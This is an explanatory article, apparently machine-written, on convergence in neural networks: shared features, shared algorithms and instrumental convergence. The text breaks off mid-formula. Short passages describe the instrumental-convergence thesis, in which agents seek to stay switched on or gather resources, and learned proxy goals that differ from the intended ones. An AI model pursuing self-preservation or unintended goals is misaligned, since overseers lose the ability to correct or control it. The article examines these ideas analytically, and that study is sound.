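# Three Kinds of Convergence in AI: Shared Features, Shared Algorithms and Shared Instrumental Goals

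## What a claim of convergence says

In artificial intelligence, convergence is the tendency of different starting points to lead to the same result. Researchers use the word for at least three different results. Those who study the insides of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, ask whether separately trained networks learn to detect the same things in their input, and whether they learn to process that input by the same steps. Philosophers and AI safety researchers usually mean instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. These claims are easy to confuse because they all predict sameness where one might have expected variety. Telling them apart requires a few terms from machine learning.

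### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a neural network steers a robot that carries parcels from a loading bay to the correct door of a warehouse. The network takes in camera images and a battery reading as numbers, transforms them in a series of layers, and outputs commands for the wheels. Its output for a given input depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small network has thousands of parameters and a large one has billions. Engineers start with random values and run a training process that changes them a little at a time until the robot drives well.

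The process needs some measure of "well". One option is a loss, a number for how wrong the network's output is. If the engineers have recordings of a human driver, the loss can be the gap between the network's command and the driver's. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would shrink the loss, and moves all of them a small step in the helpful direction. With θ for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss and η for the size of the step, each update is

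θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. A training run repeats this update many thousands of times.

The other option is to train on a reward, which scores what happens instead of comparing each command with a correct one. For example, the robot might get a point for every parcel delivered to the right door and a small deduction for every collision. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, makes the kinds of action that lead to high reward more likely. Both options produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing the robot's next action based on what it senses.

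Suppose the robot now delivers its parcels, and researchers can look inside its network. Each image sets off a pattern of activity, and the patterns across many images make up the network's representation of what it sees. If some part of the activity reliably tracks whether a door is in view, then the network encodes doors, and "door" is one of its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, uses a stricter definition. The activity must also affect behaviour, so that a researcher who artificially turns it up would see the robot act as though a door were there.

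Two robots that both encode doors can still differ in their internal algorithm, the sequence of steps by which a robot turns input into output. One might use search to reach door 14, generating several routes from something like a map, estimating their lengths and taking the shortest. Another might have only a learned turn for each junction. The two could behave identically until something unusual happens, such as a forklift blocking an aisle.

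"Goal" is the hardest of these words to define, because the reward that the engineers chose is not automatically a goal of the robot. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In its example, the designers of a bottle cap searched for a shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself does not search for anything. The robot with a learned turn for each junction may be more like the cap than like the designers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a workable test: a policy plans towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

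The robot that searches for routes to a favoured destination passes this test, though the outcome it favours need not be the one the engineers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent that heads for red things would collect the same reward there as one that heads for doors, and the two would behave differently only if the doors were another colour.

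If a robot has goals, they can be final or instrumental. A final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, which here is delivering parcels to the right doors. An instrumental subgoal is something it pursues because that helps with something else, such as keeping its battery charged so that it can deliver the parcels. A robot that rolls to the charger out of trained habit, without predicting anything about parcels, behaves the same way but doesn't have the subgoal.

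### One run settling down, many runs ending alike

Engineers also use "convergence" in an older and more common sense, which is not the one meant here. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as a state in which the loss changes very little, or not at all, from one round of training to the next. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses the word in much this way for eight training runs of a language model. Five runs "converged", ending with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three got stuck at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Convergence in this sense describes each run separately, so the five models that converged might or might not resemble one another inside.

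It takes several runs to ask the other question. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within a size, the runs differ only in their random seeds, which fix the initial parameter values and the way the training text reaches the model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, then took five runs of each size and measured how alike their predictions were at each stage of training. For any stretch of text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The measure compares the probabilities from two runs:

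conv(text so far) = E[ −KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′) ]

θ and θ′ are the parameters of the two runs, E is the average over pairs of runs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A higher conv therefore means that runs are more alike on average, and its maximum is zero.

This number rises, falls and then slowly rises again while the loss falls throughout, so settling down and ending alike are different phenomena. For about the first 16 steps, the models all spread their predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary, so they start out fairly similar. By step 256 they are much more alike, because all of them have learned how common each word is and little else. They then move sharply apart until about step 2,000, as each begins to use context in its own way. After that they slowly draw together again, the larger models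 faster than the smaller, and the smallest finish about as unlike as they began.

Two models can both get closer to the same target while becoming less similar to each other, just as two hikers climbing the same summit from the same car park by different ridges can move apart as they near the top. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if every model fitted the source of its training text perfectly, all of them would give identical predictions. Even then, the models might compute those predictions in different ways.

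### The four parts of a convergence claim

A usable claim of convergence gives a range of starting conditions, a process that runs from them, a property that tends to recur at the end, and a standard by which two instances of the property count as the same. Changing any one of these can make a true claim false. Without them, a claim such as "different runs end up alike" is too vague to test. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, complain that work on similarity between networks often leaves "similar" undefined and rarely distinguishes shared features from shared algorithms.

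Similarity between networks is less surprising when they differ in fewer ways. For example, twenty robots from the same warehouse, with the same network design and different seeds, are more likely to all encode doors than robots of different designs from different warehouses are. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) covers a narrow range of variation, asking whether two teams with the same architecture (network design) and the same data would end up with the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) covers a wider range, listing reports of similar representations across architectures, datasets and training objectives, and even between networks for images and networks for text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue that any measurement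 of similarity must state what varies between the networks. They vary only the seed, which they take to be the smallest change, to get a rough bound on how much similarity to expect under larger changes.

A claim of convergence needs to say when the process stops as well as what the process is. In the runs that Fehlauer and colleagues measured, training made the models more alike between steps 16 and 256 but not between steps 256 and 2,000.

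Gurnee and colleagues separate four levels at which two networks might match. Two networks controlling the robot might give the same wheel commands for the same images, compute those commands by the same steps, encode the same information, or contain individual parts that do the same specialised job. A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. Even behaviour can match on one measure and differ on another. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the models got similar scores partly by getting different questions right.

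*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate behaviour from representation. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair began with identical parameters, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then went through the same final training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both were at least 97%. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average, on a measure where zero is perfect agreement, and they disagreed on about 3% of test images. In a further experiment with five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 updates of common training.

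These are tiny networks on an easy task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to anything larger. The experiment also shows how much a claim of convergence depends on the standard of sameness. Mutlu's number is one minus an average similarity score, so the matched pairs were about 0.86 similar, and a researcher who required only 0.8 would have reported convergence. Mutlu also fitted simple new classifiers to the networks' internal activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers performed almost equally well for both training histories. The representations therefore agree if the standard is the same usable information about the digits, but not if it is the same geometry.

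The same issue comes up for single features. One robot might signal a door by raising the activity of units 3 and 7, another by raising that of units 12 and 40. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that features in small language models trained from different seeds match only after one model's activity is rotated to line up with the other's. It proposes counting features as the same whenever such a rotation exists. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether both robots register doors. An engineer who wants to copy a door detector directly from one robot to the other needs either features that match without rotation or the rotation itself.

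Whether two systems share an algorithm depends on how much detail we ignore. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Two programs can both do this but store their lists in different ways, so their machine code may look quite different. Any two working robots share an algorithm if the description is as loose as "turns images into wheel commands", but no two do if it is strict enough. A defensible standard lies somewhere between these extremes, and researchers do better to set it before they look at the results. Even a numerical cut-off involves a choice. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its best matches in other models beat a baseline correlation by more than 0.5. In one model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this standard,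 but they concede that no principled threshold exists.

### The three claims side by side

| Claim | Range of starting conditions | Process | Property that recurs | Standard of sameness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Seeds, training data, architectures | Training | What the networks encode about their input | A similarity score, or a match after permitted changes such as rotation |
| Shared algorithms | Seeds, training data, architectures, tasks | Training | The steps from input to output | The same steps at a stated level of detail |
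| Shared instrumental goals | Final goals | An agent's choice of means | Subgoals | The same kind of means, such as staying in operation |

The first two rows share a process and differ mainly in the property. Robots that all encode doors may still find their way by different methods. Similarly, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models can agree in their representations and still disagree in their reasoning. Robots that all search for routes may also search over maps that encode different things.

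Almost everything changes in the third row. The thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes him, that certain means would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The final goal varies. The process is an agent's selection of means to an end it already has, rather than the adjustment of parameters, and it can go on while every parameter stays fixed. The agent doesn't even need to be trained, since a hand-written planner would do. For example, three robots might plan by search, one to deliver parcels, one to count stock and one to keep the floor clean. Each would predict that a flat battery would leave its job undone, and so would put a trip to the charger into its plan.

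The property in this row also has a weaker and a stronger version. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a convergent instrumental goal as something useful for a wide range of final goals. The stronger claim is that agents will in fact pursue it, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that even if they do, how far they would go remains an open question. A charged battery is useful to the stock-counting robot whether or not the robot can predict that batteries run down, but the robot will plan a trip to the charger for that reason only if it can predict this.

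Suppose the robots in a delivery fleet differ only in their random seeds, and all of them keep their batteries charged. The range is seeds, the process is training, and the recurring property is a behaviour. This is not yet a case of the third claim, instrumental convergence, because training rewarded the same thing each time. To test that claim, the engineers would first have to establish that the robots have final goals, then give them different ones and see whether they still kept their batteries charged.

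## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

The most direct way to look for shared features is to train one network design several times and try to match units across the resulting networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. All four learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers fed the same images to every network, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and looked for units in different networks whose responses rose and fell together.

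Many units had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation close to 1, but for others the best match reached only about 0.3. Matching worked best in the first of the five layers that scan the image for local patterns, and worst in the fourth. Only some features seem to turn up in every run.

A unit in one network can lack a close match in another even when both networks encode the same information. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the variation among human faces while another covers it equally well with five. Any one-to-one pairing then leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks often represent the same information, though the individual units within each group differ. This fits the findings of Gurnee and colleagues and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that, in language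 models, few single neurons recur but features match after a rotation.

For this reason, many researchers no longer work with single units. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. But the dictionary is also trained from a random start, so if dictionaries for two models differ, the cause could be the models or the dictionary training. A fair comparison would therefore start with several dictionaries trained on the same model.

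In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the idea of recurring features into a general conjecture that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. They call this universality. Their best examples come from the early layers of image classifiers, where they found two kinds of feature in all four architectures they cite. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. "High-low frequency" detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Few people would have thought of the second kind in advance, so finding it repeatedly is more striking than finding curve detectors.

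Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and they point out a weakness in matching units by correlation. A fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to mostly the same photographs, so they correlate strongly even though they detect different things. To show that a unit detects curves, they ran further checks, such as drawing artificial curves, rotating them, and rebuilding the detector by setting its weights by hand. These checks take a lot of work for each unit, so researchers comparing whole networks usually use a single similarity score instead.

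### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It proposes that networks with different architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are photographs and sentences, and according to the hypothesis, a network trained on enough of either would learn the same model of the world behind them.

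The hypothesis concerns which inputs a network represents as similar, not which unit does what. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those able to solve more tasks were more alike, while weak networks differed from one another in many ways. Of the 78, 17 were transformers and 61 were ResNets, an older design, so some of the similarity among the best networks might come from shared design or data. They also compared image networks with language models. Both groups were transformers, but the language models had learned only from text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representation of captions resembled an image network's representation of the matching pictures.

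Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this convergence. Each extra task rules out some representations. A robot that only has to find doors could use many different encodings. If it must also count stock, avoid people and read labels, fewer encodings will work, so two such robots can differ less. Larger networks should also converge more. If there is a best representation, large networks of different designs may all be able to express something close to it, whereas small ones can only approximate it, in different ways. Large networks could also express needlessly complicated solutions, but Huh and colleagues expect a bias towards simple ones, which they think grows with size.

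These are reasons to expect fewer possible outcomes, but not necessarily just one, since a smaller set of good representations can still be very large. The existence of a best representation is also an assumption.

For an idealised case, Huh and colleagues can say exactly what the endpoint would be. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. It does this best when

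⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The left side is the inner product of the representations of a and b, which measures how similar they are. The right side is the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of how often a and b occur together to how often they would by chance. If each makes up 10% of observations and the pair makes up 3% of pairs, the ratio is 0.03/(0.1 × 0.1) = 3 and the logarithm is positive. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero.

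Suppose also that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, both unique to it. Then pictures occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, and networks trained on either will learn the same pattern of similarities. Colours come close to this. Huh and colleagues arranged colours in two ways, by how often they occur together in photographs and by using language models trained on text. Both layouts roughly matched the one people perceive.

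Images and text usually don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture may not be able to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A network can't encode information that its data leave out. They found that longer and more detailed captions made the language models' representations more like those of the image networks. They also accept that some of the convergence could come from AI researchers' tendency to favour designs that imitate people and suit the available hardware.

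### Counting shared neighbours

How alike are these representations? Huh and colleagues mainly use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, take the k other inputs whose representations are closest to its own in the first network, and do the same in the second. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

where n is the number of inputs, and N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two lists for input i.

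As a toy example, suppose two robots each represent an image by a single number. The first assigns 0 to a door, 1 to a gate, 3 to a shelf, 7 to a forklift and 12 to a person. The second assigns 0 to the door, 2 to the gate, 3 to the forklift, 7 to the shelf and 13 to the person. With k = 2, the lists are:

| Image | Neighbours in robot 1 | Neighbours in robot 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Gate, shelf | Gate, forklift | 1 of 2 |
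| Gate | Door, shelf | Door, forklift | 1 of 2 |
| Shelf | Gate, door | Forklift, gate | 1 of 2 |
| Forklift | Shelf, person | Gate, door | 0 of 2 |
| Person | Forklift, shelf | Shelf, forklift | 2 of 2 |

The lists share 5 of 10 places, so the overlap is 0.5. The score depends only on which images are close, so it would stay the same if the second robot's numbers were all ten times larger.

Huh and colleagues compared a language model with an image network using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they took the ten pictures nearest to the picture in the image network and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model, then measured what share of the pairs appeared in both lists. The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten on average. They leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak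 agreement with much left to explain.

Huh and colleagues also chose this measure after trying another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which had shown only a very weak trend. CKA scores, from 0 to 1, how closely all the pairwise similarities in one network match those in the other. They argue that this is too strict, since it hardly matters whether two networks agree on exactly how unlike an orange and Bill Gates are. That seems a fair reason, but a result is weaker evidence when the measure was chosen after seeing the results of another.

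### How much similarity chance produces

The overlap of 0.5 in the toy example is exactly the overlap expected by chance. Each image has four others to choose from, so a random list of two will on average contain one of any two given images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the general rule that two unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that fewer than two in ten neighbours are shared, but it is about 16 times the chance level for a single comparison.

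For CKA and other "spectral" measures, which use the numerical similarities between all the inputs, the baseline depends on the width of the representation, meaning how many numbers the network uses for each input. Gröger and colleagues show that unrelated representations score roughly d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations of width 64 would score about 0.06, and doubling the width to 128 would give about 0.12. The approximation holds only while d is well below n. In the comparisons between language models and image networks, d/n went as high as 8, where even unrelated random numbers can score highly. Wider networks can therefore look more alike just because they are wider, and more capable networks tend to be wider.

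Depth causes a further problem. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with two layers each give 4 chances of a lucky match, and two with 128 layers each give 16,384. For M pairs of layers, the expected maximum by chance is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ is a measure of its spread and C is a constant. The square root of the logarithm grows slowly, so depth matters less than this huge number of comparisons might suggest. But it adds to whatever inflation the width has already caused.

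Gröger and colleagues correct for both by measuring the chance level directly. They keep the first network's representations in place and shuffle the inputs of the second, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption. They then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. In their synthetic tests they did this 200 times, which gives 200 chance scores and one real score. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 191st of the 201 becomes the threshold τ, so that unrelated networks would exceed it at most about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

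calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the real score. Perfect agreement still counts as 1, and anything no better than the threshold counts as 0. For example, a CKA score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 shrinks to 0.09, while an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 barely changes, at 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other, not on an overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. The result removes most of the reason to believe in a strong global trend, but it can't rule out a weak one, because a correlation of 0.45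 remains and only a dozen language models went into these pairs.

### Relations agree more than distances

Gröger and colleagues compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses exact similarities. Networks may agree locally but not globally, or they may agree on relations but not on distances. To separate these possibilities in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) needed a measure that is global but ignores distances.

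The comparison used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the toy example, the first robot's tree links door to gate, gate to shelf, shelf to forklift and forklift to person. The second robot's tree links door to gate, gate to forklift, forklift to shelf and shelf to person. The trees share two of their four links, so their overlap is 0.5. Across the same 204 pairs of models, with the same kind of calibration, the trees in every pair overlapped more than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

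So relations do seem to converge beyond small neighbourhoods, but the two measures partly overlap. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link between an input and its single nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links in any tree are between nearest neighbours. This may largely explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores rank the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues note that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

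They next asked whether the networks also agree on how long the shared links are. After rescaling the distances in each network, they gave each shared link a weight

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks and τ, which has nothing to do with the threshold above, sets how tolerant the comparison is. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its value at τ = 1 and 39% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 it keeps almost nothing.

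| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the fall alone is weak evidence. By a rough calculation, these figures are what one would see if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20%, which is still loose agreement. The better evidence is that larger, more capable models agree more about which items belong together, but this trend fades as the test gets stricter and is much weaker for exact distances. The local and global scores fell at nearly the same rate until the strictest settings, so whether a test measures relations or distances appears to matter more than whether it is local or global.

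### Likeness that training did not produce

Shuffling the inputs tests whether two networks are more alike than chance, but not whether learning made them alike. Even a network with random parameters tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so two untrained networks can reflect the same pattern in the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models and only 0.612 for trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure.

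Width may have inflated both numbers if nobody corrected for it. Part of the similarity probably also comes from the architecture and the test inputs, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues, because a representation depends on both the trained model and its input data. To show that training causes convergence, a study therefore needs untrained networks as a second baseline, alongside shuffled inputs.

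In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a simulated scene would change after an action, such as pushing an object, and compared them at several points in training. These predictors all had the same design, but each received its input from a different, already trained image network. Early in training, the predictors were mostly less alike than the image networks that fed them. By the tenth pass through the data they had often become more alike again, so their similarity did not simply carry over from the image networks.

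The exception was the predictor fed by a ResNet. It stayed unlike the reference predictor, which was fed by a transformer. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture. However, the ResNet version was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence only among capable networks. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of architecture and ability, though they report that similarity was partly independent of planning ability.

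Even if training clearly caused networks to converge, it would remain unclear what they had converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs but also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes misrepresent a horse as a dog, or it might represent "dogs or badly lit horses". The state's correlations with the world don't settle which, and a similarity score consists only of correlations. Two networks could therefore match perfectly even if both misrepresent some horses as dogs.

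Landau and Keren think that answering the question requires describing what a state does within the system, including which later steps use it and how it contributes to success or failure. Without that, they argue, the evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. It is even weaker evidence that such networks would favour the same outcomes.

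### Features that people cannot see

Some of the best evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features concerns features that no person would notice, rather than familiar ones like doors and dogs. It comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a human to see, so that a network misclassifies them. To make one, an attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

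An image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture and a separate sample of training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because the networks have learned the same real but fragile patterns in the data.

For a task with two labels, y = +1 for "door" and y = −1 for "no door", they define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This definition is broader than "a property that some network encodes", because a feature can exist in the data even if no network uses it.

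- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the correct label: E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over the data.
- It is **robustly useful** if it still does so after the worst change that an attacker may make: E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ ranges over the permitted changes.
- It is **useful but non-robust** if it meets the first condition and there is no γ ≥ 0 for which it meets the second.

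Suppose the outline of a door has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and tiny changes to the pixels can reduce this only to 0.5. Suppose also that the paint on the warehouse's doors leaves a faint grain in the images, and that the grain has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, which tiny changes can push to −0.3. Only the outline is robust. But ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will learn to rely on the grain at least as much as on the outline.

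"Useful" here describes only a correlation. It doesn't mean that the network, the engineers or anyone else wants the feature, and it leaves open whether anything training produces should be called instrumental.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person. For example, they took an ordinary picture of a dog and altered the pixels very slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

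They did this in two ways, choosing the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every picture of one class to the same new class. They used two collections of images, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet. The accuracies on ordinary test pictures were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
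| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content then consistently points to the wrong answer. If all dogs are labeled "cat" in training, a network that learned what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs cats. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have learned something else, which was present in the tiny alterations and also occurs in unaltered pictures of cats.

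The random labels leave slight doubt, because the alterations might add some visible, robust information. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leak could account for only a small amount of accuracy. The problem doesn't affect the fixed rule, where robust features point to the wrong class.

If attacks carry over between networks because the networks share fragile features, they should carry over most often to architectures that learn those features well. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by using one network, a ResNet-50, to make a relabelled set of pictures and training five architectures on it. The architectures that then did better on ordinary test pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is close to a direct demonstration of shared features,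 because the features pass from one network to another through the training pictures and work in both.

### What later work disputes

Not every adversarial example fits this account, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built alterations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and found that training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of parameters. This division fits the convergence claim fairly well, since an attack tends to transfer when networks have learned the same fragile features, but not when it exploits an error specific to one network. Adversarial examples are therefore evidence of shared features only when they transfer between networks.

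Researchers disagree more about what the fragile features are. They could be quirks of a dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise in the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are instead tied to small, meaningful parts of the image, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If networks share dataset quirks, those trained on unrelated collections of photographs should have fewer fragile features in common, whereas a shared sensitivity to noses and whiskers should remain when the dataset changes. Ilyas and colleagues discuss transfer between networks trained on separate samples from the same source, which is consistent with both explanations.

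*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are broadly useful. If they were as useful as the natural features of an image, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just predict the labels for one classification task. This standard is stricter than correlation with a label, so a feature could fail it and still meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition. But the Platonic hypothesis is about representations that serve many tasks, so a pattern that helps with only one set of labels would be a poor candidate for part of a shared model of reality, however many networks learned it.

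If networks share both robust and fragile features, removing the fragile ones might make the networks more alike. Engineers can do this with adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and adjusts the network until it classifies them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also removed fragile features from the training data itself. They used an adversarially trained network to construct images that keep only the features it relies on, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust, even when its architecture differed from the first network's.

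Their theory gives some reason to expect robust training to make networks more alike. In a simple case with two overlapping clouds of points, they prove that a classifier trained without an adversary measures distance in a way that depends entirely on the data. As the permitted attack gets stronger, this learned measure blends with ordinary distance between inputs, which doesn't depend on the data. Robust training would then lead different networks to measure distance more similarly. But the proof covers a very simple classifier, and the experiments measure accuracy under attack, not how alike the networks are inside. The common measure would also come from the engineers, who decide which changes to an image are too small to matter. Two teams that made different choices could produce networks that are equally robust, each to its own kind of change, but no more alike than networks trained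 without an adversary.

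## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm

Two networks can encode the same features and give the same answers, yet compute the answers from those features in different steps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example from noisy on-off units. In one system, the signal travels from input to output through all the other units. In the other, it travels down a single chain. Two time steps after the input, both systems give each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials.

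Researchers designed that pair by hand, so it shows only that the same behaviour can come from different algorithms. Training might still favour one algorithm. The most detailed studies of this question use small arithmetic tasks, where researchers know every correct answer and can often work out most of a network's steps.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again at 12 (written here as 0). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Each network learned an embedding for every hour, a list of numbers that represents that hour. In the two networks they analysed most closely, the embeddings arranged the hours around circles.

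One way to use such a circle is the Clock method, which Zhong and colleagues credit to earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, it works like this:

1. Place both inputs on the circle. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their coordinates (cosine, then sine) are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is 390° minus a full turn.
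3. Score every possible answer c by how close its own point is to this one. Hour 1 scores 1, hours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and hour 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The Pizza method starts with the same circle but never adds the angles. It takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which falls inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre. Here are three pairs that add up to 1:

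| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |

Doubling the direction gives the answer. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30°, or hour 1. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 10 and 3, the approximation gives a direction of about 27°, which is still closest to hour 1.

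The two methods give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

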